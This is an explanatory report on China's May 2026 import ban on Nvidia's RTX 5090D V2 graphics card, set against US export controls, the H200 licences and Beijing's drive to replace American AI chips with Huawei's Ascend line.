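# China's May 2026 ban on an Nvidia chip and the drive to replace American AI hardware

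## What China banned in May 2026

On 15 May 2026 Chinese customs reportedly added Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090D V2 to a list of banned imports. Nvidia is the American company whose chips train and run most of the world's large AI models. The RTX 5090D V2 is a graphics card, the part of a desktop computer that draws the pictures in video games, but Chinese AI developers had been buying it too. Nvidia made it only for China and weakened it to stay within United States export limits. Beijing was already pressing its technology companies to replace American AI hardware with domestic chips, chiefly the Ascend line from the telecoms and electronics company Huawei. Most observers saw the ban as another step in that effort.

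### The evidence for a ban

The Financial Times broke the news on 19 May, four days after the listing, according to the dates in Trivium China's *Beijing reportedly bans imports of some gaming chips* (2026). Its reporters had seen a copy of the customs document and had two sources with knowledge of the matter. According to the story's opening, which OODA Loop's *China banned Nvidia’s gaming chip during Jensen Huang’s visit* quotes, the card is on "a list of banned goods at China's customs checkpoints". The public knows little about the document beyond the product name, the list and the date.

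Traders told HKEPC, a Hong Kong hardware site, that customs had notified Chinese board makers that it would not approve the card, and logistics firms that it would not issue import permits. One manufacturer said it did not know why. HKEPC labelled its report partly as market rumour. Mujtaba translates the report in *China Slams the Door on NVIDIA’s RTX 5090 D v2*. *Second best not good enough says China*, by the graphics-industry analysts Jon Peddie Research, also reports that board makers received unexplained notices, but it relies on HKEPC and so is not independent confirmation.

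No Chinese authority has publicly explained the ban. In the week the news broke, The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports* noted that customs had published no notice, and that nobody had disclosed whether the basis was national security, competition law or procurement policy. It is also unclear how long the ban will last and whether it covers bare chips as well as finished cards. The scope matters because graphics-card companies commonly buy bare chips from Nvidia and mount them on boards in Chinese factories.

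The Chinese government does not seem to have confirmed or reversed the ban later either. According to the transcript, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 20, 2026* (2026), reporters asked about Taiwan, Ebola and American farm exports, but nobody raised the card. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2026), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists the restriction as in force with no revocation date. However, the entry describes the government as having "reportedly" imposed the restriction and dates it to 20 May, after the newspaper story, so it looks more like a record of the press coverage than a check on it.

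Colorful, the leading graphics-card supplier in mainland China, disputes the ban. In early June it was showing a new version of the RTX 5090D V2 at Computex, the Taipei computer fair. When Mujtaba (2026) asked about the ban for *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*, the company answered that there had been no such decision and that it was still making and selling the card.

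Colorful had stock to sell and little reason to announce that supply was ending, but retail listings partly support its account. A price table in Mujtaba (2026), *NVIDIA & AMD Graphics Card Prices See Massive Increase in China*, shows the card on sale on 26 July, ten weeks after the listing, at JD, Taobao and Pinduoduo, three of China's big online marketplaces. The cheapest offer was about $3,140, or 29% above the Chinese list price. If the ban had made the card scarce, its mark-up should have been well above those on cards that weren't banned. It was only slightly higher than the 24% on the RTX 5070 Ti and the 28% on the larger-memory RTX 5060 Ti, and Mujtaba attributes the general rise to the cost of memory. In late October, merchants at Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics market, were still quoting about CNY30,000 ($4,500) for an "RTX 5090D", according to Yicai Global's *Prices of High-End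 Consumer Discrete Graphics Cards at Shenzhen Huaqiangbei Market Rise*, though it is unclear which version they meant.

This is all consistent with the Financial Times report. Blocking imports at the border does not outlaw the sale of cards already in the country, and a factory with stockpiled chips can keep producing for months. Customs very probably did list the card, but shops still had it in July. Nobody outside the trade can say how much of that supply was old stock and how much was due to loose enforcement.

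### The timing

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was in Beijing on the day of the listing. He had joined President Trump's state visit at the last minute, boarding Air Force One in Alaska. Investors hoped he would return with approval to sell the H200, a stronger data-centre chip that Washington had licensed for China. He returned without it, and a week later Nvidia was still unsure whether any sales would follow, according to Caixin's *Nvidia Still Not Sure It Can Sell H200 Chips in China* (2026).

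Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town* suggests that Beijing may have been signalling that it does not need America's weakened chips. Semafor sees the ban as a sign of China's determination to produce advanced chips at home. The manufacturer who spoke to HKEPC guessed that the government probably found the downgraded product insulting. He doubted that the ban would help Chinese AI chips at all, since Nvidia had already limited the card's AI performance.

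The summit offers little evidence that the ban was a reply to Washington. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that the two sides "did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting", according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026). Huang sounded relaxed in an interview on 18 May, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s CEO Sees China Opening Market to AI Chips From US* (2026). He said that the Chinese government had to decide how much of its market to protect and that "over time the market will open". But he spoke a day before the story broke, and HKEPC's sources say that the ban surprised Nvidia.

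The card accounts for a low-single-digit percentage of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, according to The Next Web. But the ban is broader than the orders Beijing has given to particular buyers. Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) describes one such order from September 2025, when China's internet regulator told companies including Alibaba to cancel orders for another Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 6000D. Because the May 2026 ban is enforced at customs, it applies to every importer, including those who supply gamers.

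### The card

Nvidia launched the RTX 5090, its top gaming card, in January 2025, along with the RTX 5090D, a Chinese version with reduced AI performance. Washington then tightened its rules and blocked that version too, by barring exports to China of chips that could move 1,400 gigabytes or more per second between processor and memory. The RTX 5090D V2, which went on sale in August 2025, is just under that limit at 1,344 gigabytes per second, compared with 1,792 for the ordinary card. It also has 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32. Asia Times describes the same pattern in Nvidia's data-centre products, where each tightening of the American rules since 2022 has led to another reduced model. The best known of these China-specific chips is the H20, a data-centre chip.

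The reductions barely affect gaming. *Обзор видеоускорителя Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2* (Воробьев, 2026), a review for the Russian site iXBT, found the V2 about 5% slower than the RTX 5090, and only at high screen resolutions. Воробьев concluded that the cuts mainly affect work with modern AI models.

### What an AI model asks of a chip

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. To use it, a computer multiplies those numbers with the input and adds up the results, billions of times over. Graphics cards are good at this because drawing a scene also requires many simple calculations at once. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is any chip built or used for this arithmetic, including data-centre processors and gaming cards used for AI.

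The work is either training or inference. Training runs the model over large amounts of data and adjusts its parameters after each batch. Pre-training is the first and largest stage, and post-training refines the result, for example by teaching the model to follow instructions. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, which must exchange results constantly, so the links between chips matter as much as the chips. Inference means running the finished model to answer users, which a small model can do on a single card.

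Inference has two stages that rely on different parts of the chip. A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage, prefill, it reads the user's prompt and can process all the tokens together. In the second, decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Prefill needs mostly arithmetic, while decode needs mostly memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can travel from memory to processor.

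Memory bandwidth can limit a chip's speed far more than its arithmetic does. For example, a model with 10 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 10 gigabytes, and the chip must fetch all of it to write one token. On a chip with a memory bandwidth of 1,000 gigabytes per second, that takes 10 milliseconds. If the chip does 100 trillion operations per second, the arithmetic, at about two operations per parameter, takes only 0.2 milliseconds. The chip therefore writes at most 100 tokens per second, and its arithmetic units are idle 98% of the time.

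A second chip that does arithmetic four times as fast but has the same memory would still write 100 tokens per second. It would read a 2,000-token prompt four times as fast, because a chip can fetch the parameters once and apply them to every token in the prompt. The arithmetic then takes 0.4 seconds on the first chip and 0.1 seconds on the second.

In practice, services reduce this problem by answering many users at once. Each read of the model's weights from memory then produces a token for every user, using computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle. This helps less with long conversations, because the chip must also fetch each conversation's stored context.

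By the same calculation, the RTX 5090D V2 could generate up to 134 tokens per second with this model, and the ordinary RTX 5090 up to 179. The V2's smaller memory also limits which models it can run well, because a model has to fit in memory. A model with 14 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 28 gigabytes, which the ordinary card has but the V2 doesn't.

Data-centre accelerators avoid the bottleneck by using high-bandwidth memory (HBM), layers of memory chips stacked beside the processor and linked to it by thousands of connections. The H200's HBM moves about 4,800 gigabytes per second, more than three times as much as the V2's ordinary graphics memory. HBM is hard to make and scarce in China.

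### Why AI developers wanted a gaming card

Those figures make the V2 look like a poor choice, and Jon Peddie Research calls it unsuitable for serious AI training or inference. The Next Web, however, reports that Chinese buyers who could not get Nvidia's data-centre chips were using the card instead, and could install it in racks for both training and inference. Asia Times writes mostly about hobbyists, who run freely available models such as Meta's Llama or China's DeepSeek at home.

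Much of the disagreement is over what counts as serious AI work. The card has no fast direct link to other cards, so it is badly suited to training a large model across thousands of chips. One card or a few are enough to train a small model or adjust one that somebody else has trained. Some firms rebuilt the board, and Mujtaba cites reports of AI companies using V2 cards with the memory doubled to 48 gigabytes. Firms would be unlikely to pay for that if the card had no AI use. These accounts don't establish how many cards went to AI work and how many to games.

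The V2 appealed partly because it uses Blackwell, the same generation of Nvidia technology as the data-centre products that Washington keeps out of China. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times said the ban amounted to closing "a back channel" to Blackwell computing power.

Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a set of software tools and ready-made routines that the company has built up since 2007, and much of the world's AI code is written for it. CUDA works much the same on gaming cards and data-centre chips, so a team can write and test a program on a gaming card and later move it to a data-centre chip. Huawei's equivalent for its Ascend chips is CANN, and a team that switches to Ascend has to make its code work with CANN.

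Other Nvidia cards stayed on sale. The RTX 5080, the next model down, falls outside the American controls, and nobody has reported a Chinese ban on it. The July price table lists it and the rest of the current gaming range down to the RTX 5050. US export rules bar the sale of the ordinary RTX 5090 in China, although JD briefly offered it in May, according to TweakTown's *Popular Chinese retailer JD briefly listed banned RTX 5090*. The RTX 5080 is a tolerable substitute for gamers, and is several times faster than the best Chinese graphics card, according to Asia Times. It is a worse substitute for AI work because it has 16 gigabytes of memory.

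### What a replacement would take

To take over this work, a Chinese accelerator would need enough computing power, enough fast memory and software that developers are willing to use. A manufacturer would also have to produce it in large quantities, which is difficult.

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. Names such as 7 nm and 3 nm were once measurements but are now mostly labels. Later nodes fit more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, into the same area, and their chips can usually do more work with the same electricity. A company limited to an older node can make up some of the difference by using more chips and more power.

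Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work. Factories make many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer. If a wafer has room for 60 chips and 30 of them work, the yield is 50%, and each good chip costs twice what it would if all had worked. AI accelerators tend to have lower yields because they are large, so a single flaw can ruin a bigger piece of the wafer. A factory with low yield can therefore process many wafers and deliver few usable chips.

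Stopping Nvidia cards at customs does not produce more Ascend chips, and developers who relied on the RTX 5090D V2 still need hardware to run their models. The ban makes sense as industrial policy only if domestic suppliers can make enough chips, of good enough quality, to meet Chinese demand.

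## Beijing's policy of replacing American AI chips

For several years, the American government was the main obstacle to selling Nvidia's best chips in China. By the spring of 2026, Washington had licensed the sale of hundreds of thousands of H200s to Chinese companies, but Beijing was telling those companies to wait. The customs listing of the RTX 5090D V2 on 15 May came one day after news of the licences.

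### How China went from buying to refusing

In late August 2022 the US Commerce Department ordered Nvidia to stop selling the A100, then its most important data-centre chip, to Chinese customers. The order put about $400 million of sales at risk, according to The Wire China (2023). Chinese demand was strong and extended beyond the big internet companies. By mid-2022 High-Flyer, the investment firm behind the AI developer DeepSeek, had bought more than 10,000 A100s, according to Financial Times reporting cited in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

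Washington issued broader rules that October and tightened them a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20. In September 2024, Bloomberg reported that Chinese regulators had issued guidance discouraging AI companies from using the chip. Nvidia's shares fell 2.2% on the news, according to Fortune (2024).

In the spring of 2025 companies were still buying, and stockpiled around a million H20s worth about $12 billion, according to Datamation's *China Bans Tech Firms from Buying Nvidia Chips*. They had good reason to hurry, because in April the Trump administration tightened its licensing rules and sales of the H20 stopped. In July it told Nvidia it would grant the licences after all, Fortune (2025) reported.

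By then Beijing was less keen on the chip. At the end of July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in the H20, hidden features that would let an outsider track or control it. In August officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had added to the reluctance by saying on television that America should sell China enough chips to get its developers addicted to American technology. The Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials found the remark insulting.

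Beijing went further on Monday, September 15, when it accused Nvidia of violating China's anti-monopoly law, as Reuters (2025) reported. News also emerged that week that the internet regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to end their tests and orders of the RTX Pro 6000D. Regulators said that domestic chips now performed about as well as the Nvidia models available in China, according to Datamation. American rules had already weakened those models, which made them easier to match. Huang responded that the United States and China had "larger agendas" to work out. One investment officer, quoted in The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Huang caught between US Chinas larger agendas*, took him to mean that Nvidia had become a pawn.

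Huawei, which had kept its chip business secret for years, published its plans the same week. Its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, announced plans for four new AI chips by 2028, according to Caixin's *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China* (2025). He promised a new release every year, each with twice the computing power of the last.

In November 2025, Reuters reported that the government had told data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on projects further along case by case. DeepLearning.AI's *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* interprets the ban as a signal that China is willing to do without American hardware. It leaves open whether the signal reflected confidence in Huawei or was a bluff.

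### The H200 licences

The H200 was a harder test of the policy because it was far better than the chips Beijing had been turning away. It does about six times as much arithmetic as the H20. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow H200 exports to China, and the Commerce Department followed with a rule on 13 January 2026. Under the rule, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), officials consider each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal, as they had before. The rule also covers the MI325X, a comparable chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD.

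The terms required buyers to show that they had adequate security procedures and barred military use of the chips. Nvidia could sell China no more than half the volume it sold in the United States, and the US government would take up to 25% of the revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. The chips also had to pass through the United States for inspection on their way from the factory in Taiwan.

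Beijing gave mixed signals that January. Reuters first reported that customs officials had told logistics agents the H200 could not enter China, and that the government had told technology companies to buy the chip only when necessary. Later that month, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, Reuters reported that China had agreed to import several hundred thousand of the chips, the first of them for three internet companies.

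Chinese customs probably had no lawful H200 shipments to block in the first six weeks after the January rule, although The Deep Dive's *China Is Building a World Without Nvidia* claims that they blocked every shipment. On 24 February David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a congressional committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). His department had not approved any sales either, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China*. American licensing rules alone were enough to keep the chips out until then, because Nvidia could not lawfully ship them without a licence.

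Nvidia most likely halted production of the H200 for China by early March and resumed it later that month. The Deep Dive, writing in May, says that by March the company had halted production and moved the factory capacity to its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, but does not mention a restart. Trivium China's *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026) says that Nvidia restarted production in March, after Chinese customers placed orders. Both accounts are probably right, since a restart implies an earlier halt.

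The orders did not lead to deliveries. At the end of April, Lutnick said Nvidia still had not sold a single H200 to China. He said Beijing was blocking purchases to protect its own chip industry, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, blamed Nvidia's terms, which required customers to pay upfront with no refund. The complaint was self-serving but had some substance, because Chinese buyers would lose their money if Washington reversed its policy again, as it had on the H20.

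On 14 May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Reuters reported that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the retailer JD.com. Each company could buy up to 75,000 chips. Lenovo and Foxconn had licences to distribute them. No buyer had received any, and Beijing had told its technology companies to wait, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*.

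Exporters asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, according to licence records that Congress released in November 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). The figures cover Nvidia and AMD from December 2025 to May 2026. If Peters was right in February, Washington granted all of these approvals in about three months.

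The records roughly match the Reuters report, since ten buyers at the reported limit of 75,000 chips each would total 750,000. But Tencent had approval for 150,000, twice that limit, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The extra 75,000 may be AMD chips or fall under a second licence. The sellers made the applications, so the 3.4 million figure is not a count of firm orders, but they probably would not have applied for so many chips without interested customers.

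By mid-May, the Chinese government seems to have been the main remaining obstacle to H200 sales in China. Chinese companies had placed orders in March, Tencent had signalled that it would buy, and the American licences were in place. A small number of H200s did reach China from the summer.

### How Beijing enforces the policy

China has no published law against buying American AI chips. The government relies mostly on informal instructions, with officials summoning or calling companies to say what they should not buy. Journalists' sources revealed the H20 guidance of 2024, the RTX Pro 6000D order and the advice to wait for the H200, and no agency appears to have published the text of any of them. Informal instructions let the government quietly exempt a company or change course altogether, and they leave Washington no written rule to challenge.

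Informal pressure works well on a few large companies that need official goodwill, but it is much less practical against thousands of small importers. For them, the government uses customs controls. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that customs officers were inspecting chip shipments at major ports to make sure companies had stopped ordering Nvidia's China-specific products. The listing of the RTX 5090D V2 extended this approach to a consumer product. Customs controls do not stop smugglers from bringing in chips or Chinese companies from renting them in other countries.

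The most important procurement rule for public bodies covers state-funded data centres. In December 2025 the Financial Times also reported that the government had added AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, to a list of approved suppliers for the public sector. These rules give domestic chipmakers guaranteed customers, which helps them pay for the next generation of chips. The rules do not apply to data centres that Alibaba or ByteDance build with their own money, so Beijing still needs informal instructions there.

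The state also spends heavily on the industry. In 2024 it set up the third round of its main semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, with CNY344 billion (about $47 billion). In January 2025 it added an AI investment fund, which Datamation puts at $8.4 billion. Late that year, press reports described plans for further chip incentives worth up to $70 billion. These totals overstate what AI chips receive, because the money is spread over many years and also pays for factories, equipment and other chips.

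According to the Financial Times, several provinces with many data centres cut power bills by up to half for those that use domestic chips. This helps offset the higher running costs of Chinese accelerators, which generally need more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work. If a domestic chip needs 40% more electricity for a given job, for example, a data centre paying half price would spend 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 times what the power would cost for an Nvidia chip at the full rate, a saving of 30%. The subsidy doesn't make the chip faster or its software easier to use.

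### The self-sufficiency targets

Commentators most often cite a target of 80% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2030, up from 33% in 2024. The Deep Dive attributes the target to thirteen executives of leading Chinese chip companies, including the memory maker Yangtze Memory and the equipment maker Naura, and says it is also in the 2026–2030 five-year plan.

It is doubtful that the 80% figure comes from the plan. The Communist Party's Central Committee adopted official recommendations for the plan in October 2025. They call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits and several other technologies, but give no percentage. DW reports that the plan plays down earlier goals of chip dominance. The plan mentions AI more than 50 times in 141 pages and treats advanced chips as one layer of a larger system that also includes models, cloud services and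 applications. The 80% figure is best treated as an industry pledge that fits the government's direction.

The figure also covers all semiconductors, not just AI chips. It includes the simple ones in cars and washing machines, which Chinese factories already make in large numbers, so China could get close to 80% while still importing its best accelerators.

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in early 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards over 70% self-sufficiency by 2028, according to CSIS. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, set a similar target of 70% self-sufficiency in core components and key materials by 2025. If the 33% figure is right, chips fell far short of it. Tim Rühlig of the European Union Institute for Security Studies told DW that China might need "a decade or so" to catch up.

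### Ding Xuexiang's role

Ding Xuexiang is the most senior official publicly associated with the drive. He is the executive vice premier and one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top decision-making body. He also heads the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, which coordinates research policy across ministries. The Wall Street Journal has reported that the commission played a part in the drive and that Ding warned companies that were reluctant to switch.

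On 29 April 2026, sixteen days before the customs listing, Ding gave a speech on AI at the Digital China Summit in Fuzhou. According to Trivium China's translation, he said China's AI had to follow "the path of independent innovation" to withstand containment, and he called for breakthroughs along the whole chain of core technologies. Trivium summarises his message as self-reliance "at all costs", but the phrase is Trivium's own. The official account, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026), lists self-reliance as one of five priorities. Another is international cooperation, including on computing power. The speech did not announce a ban on foreign chips, and the official account does not mention Nvidia.

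Ding made his support for Huawei clearer the following week. On 8 May the main evening news on state television showed Ren hosting him at a Huawei chip laboratory in Shanghai. The laboratory had never appeared on national television, according to Deng in *Huawei’s secretive chip lab featured on prime-time TV ahead of Trump’s trip*. The broadcast did not reveal what the laboratory was working on.

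The public record does not show whether Ding ordered the ban on the RTX 5090D V2 or who asked customs to impose it. Several agencies have acted against Nvidia, including the internet regulator, the market regulator and customs. Given the timing and Ding's position, the decision was probably at least consistent with what he wanted.

### Why Beijing banned the card

Industrial policy is the simplest explanation for the ban. If Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's chips, more of their money goes to Huawei and its domestic rivals, and more of their engineers learn to write software for domestic chips. The software matters because few developers will leave CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, while they can still get hardware that runs it.

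American officials favour this explanation. Trump told reporters on his way home from Beijing that China was not buying the H200 "because they want to develop their own", and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called the Chinese "very committed to domestic production", according to The Deep Dive. Both had an interest in making the failed sales look like China's choice, but the Chinese government's actions support their explanation. It began discouraging the H20 in 2024, before the disputes of Trump's second term, and has since backed domestic chips with subsidies and procurement rules.

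The choice of card also fits a policy of protecting Chinese makers of AI chips, which would start with the most powerful card. Customs listed the strongest current gaming card that Nvidia could legally sell in China and apparently left the RTX 5080 alone. A ban meant to protect Chinese makers of gaming cards would have covered the whole range.

The H200 is hard to reconcile with this account, because a government set on forcing companies onto domestic chips would hardly have agreed in January to import several hundred thousand H200s. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that Beijing wants to push Nvidia out in the long term but secure its chips for now, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* (2026). This would explain why Beijing was firmest about the H20, the RTX Pro 6000D and the RTX 5090D V2 but wavered on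 the H200. The first three are the weakened products that domestic chips come closest to matching, so China loses least by refusing them, while the H200 is harder to replace.

Chinese authorities have also raised the fear that American chips could be tracked or shut down remotely, and the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over this in July 2025. There was some reason to worry about the future, because members of the US Congress had proposed requiring exported AI chips to verify their location. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or "kill switches", and the regulator has not published evidence that they do. The requirement that H200s pass through the United States for inspection must have increased the suspicion.

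Security fears help to explain why Beijing removed foreign chips from state-funded data centres, but they do not explain the ban on the RTX 5090D V2 well. The RTX 5080 stayed on sale, although it belongs to the same generation and runs on the same Nvidia software, so a back door in one card would probably be in the other. The regulator also publicised its concerns about the H20, whereas customs has said nothing about the RTX 5090D V2.

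A broader security worry, losing access to the chips, is more plausible. Washington cut off the A100 in 2022 and the H20 in 2025, both times with little warning. A Chinese company that relies on Nvidia hardware can lose its supply because of a decision in another country, even if every chip is exactly what Nvidia says it is. Ding's talk of withstanding containment is about this risk. The risk is a reason to want a domestic industry, so this security concern is part of the case for industrial policy.

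The argument that Beijing is bargaining rests mostly on timing. Customs listed the card on the last day of Trump's visit, and the laboratory broadcast came days before he arrived. Deng points out that Huawei had published its roadmap a day before a scheduled call between Trump and President Xi Jinping. Critics say Washington has also treated chips as something to trade. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip" with China, as quoted in The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*.

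Huawei's announcements were public and may well have been meant for an American audience. The ban became known only through press reports, days after the listing, and nobody has reported a demand attached to it. It would have been of little use as a threat in negotiations while the American side did not know about it. By then Beijing was also acting against Nvidia or in favour of Huawei almost every month, so a few of these steps were bound to fall close to a summit or a call.

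The best explanation of the ban is therefore industrial policy, driven by fear of another American cut-off, though no official has confirmed this. The policy may be a bad one. Trivium China calls the refusal of the H200 "a huge mistake" that protects chipmakers but directly harms the companies that make AI models. Trivium estimates that Chinese AI labs earn roughly a hundredth of what their American rivals do, and the labs had been complaining for months that they lacked the chips to serve their customers. Huawei and Cambricon also need these labs as customers, and labs that can't grow will buy fewer chips from any supplier.

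## The main views on whether Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's

The policy will harm Chinese AI companies only briefly if Chinese chips can soon replace the ones Beijing refuses. Otherwise, it could hold the companies back for years. Beijing and Huawei think that replacement has already begun, while many American supporters of export controls think it won't be possible this decade. Jensen Huang warns that it becomes more likely each time a government shuts Nvidia out. China's internet companies have to run their services on whatever chips they can get, and they want both Chinese and American ones.

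### The case that replacement is under way

Huawei doesn't claim that its chips match Nvidia's best one for one. Guo Ping, its supervisory board chair, told new recruits in September 2026 that the company was "closing the gap by innovating chip architectures", according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). He cited Apple, which didn't lead in processors at first but made excellent products by redesigning its chips and improving its software. Guo wants Huawei's Ascend chips to be able to run every AI model, in China and abroad.

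By May 2026 Huawei's supporters could cite existing products. The Ascend 950PR, its chip for prefill, was in mass production by the first quarter, according to Epoch AI, a research group otherwise sceptical about Huawei's prospects. DeepSeek had adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips. DeepSeek has since made plans to install at least 160,000 of the Ascend 950DT, the version with faster memory, at a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

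Chinese chips also only have to compete with what Chinese companies can lawfully buy, and Washington does not let Nvidia sell its best chips in China. Chinese regulators compared domestic chips with the Nvidia chips allowed for sale there in 2025, but the comparison became less favorable to domestic chips once Washington licensed the H200.

Huawei says it can make up for the shortcomings of its single chips by networking more of them together, in linked machines it calls SuperPoDs. Seven chips that each do a seventh as much arithmetic as a rival chip can in principle do the same work, if the links between them are fast enough to keep them all supplied with data. Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, largely agrees. He wrote that the "effective gap is narrowing" and credited better packaging, optical links and the joint design of hardware and software. Large clusters of weaker chips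 use more electricity, but several provinces subsidise the power.

Many jobs may not need powerful chips. *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert who heads a Beijing research institute, as saying that "many inference tasks don't need high-end chips at all". His example is a robot that handles its movements with a small model and uses a larger one only for complex tasks. A company that matches its hardware to each job could move much of its work to domestic chips, which Xiang says are also attractive on cost. He accepts that training the largest models still requires advanced hardware.

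The last part of the case is that the orders Beijing steers to Chinese chipmakers today will pay for better chips later. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He did not predict that the strategy would succeed. Xiang argues that once developers have adapted their software to domestic hardware, Nvidia will face tougher competition in China even if Washington relaxes its rules.

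On this reasoning, Beijing can concede that its policy is costly now and still think it is right.

### The case that China makes too few chips, and too weak

Epoch AI makes the most detailed case that Chinese chips will not replace Nvidia's this decade. Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia and each one is less powerful, so its shortfall in total computing power is larger than either gap alone. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

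American export controls contribute to both shortfalls. They restrict China's supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many good accelerators Huawei can build. They also prevent China from getting the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers. Epoch therefore expects SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, to get no further than the equivalent of a 5 nm process before the end of the decade.

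Huawei can still improve its chips by fitting more silicon into each package, but Nvidia is doing the same, and its manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, can print transistors about twice as densely. Huawei could therefore double performance with each generation, as it has promised, and remain behind. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

Solving the memory problem would not be enough either. Epoch expects the shortage to ease considerably by 2028 as Chinese memory makers expand. But by then Nvidia should get far more computing from each gigabyte of memory, so the weakness of Huawei's chips would matter more than it does now.

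In the long term, Huawei hopes to get around the limits of SMIC's process with a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks layers of circuits. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030. Epoch expects Nvidia to be stacking denser layers two years earlier.

Epoch calls large systems the area where Huawei is arguably most competitive. It says Huawei might eventually catch up if it did better than Nvidia at stacking, greatly improved its software, gained access to a leading process node and made many more chips. Epoch thinks this is unlikely to happen by 2030.

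Epoch's analysis covers what Huawei can make, not Beijing's refusal of foreign chips. But if domestic factories can't fill the gap, each Nvidia chip that customs turns away leaves China with less computing power. Trivium China reached this conclusion when it called the refusal of the H200 a huge mistake.

American supporters of export controls start from similar premises but want the opposite outcome. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that "we should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China". He warns that access to American chips could speed up Chinese AI development, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). If he is right, Beijing helps achieve the aim of the export controls whenever it refuses an American chip. Anthropic also has a commercial interest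 in the controls because it competes with Chinese AI developers.

The controls have support from both parties in Congress. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) reproduces both statements. Neither senator's argument depends on an estimate of what Huawei can produce, so both would presumably want the controls even if Huawei were closer to catching up.

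### Huang's warning

Huang has argued for years that export controls backfire. In May 2025 he told investors that China's AI market, which he put at $50 billion, was "effectively closed to US industry", and that the restrictions had strengthened Chinese competitors. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country". After the May summit he said that Nvidia had held about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls and was "competing just fine". He acknowledged that its Chinese rivals had become "giants", according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press report.

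He argues that Nvidia's absence gives Huawei revenue and, perhaps more importantly, developers who use CANN and report its faults, both of which Huawei would struggle to win on its own.

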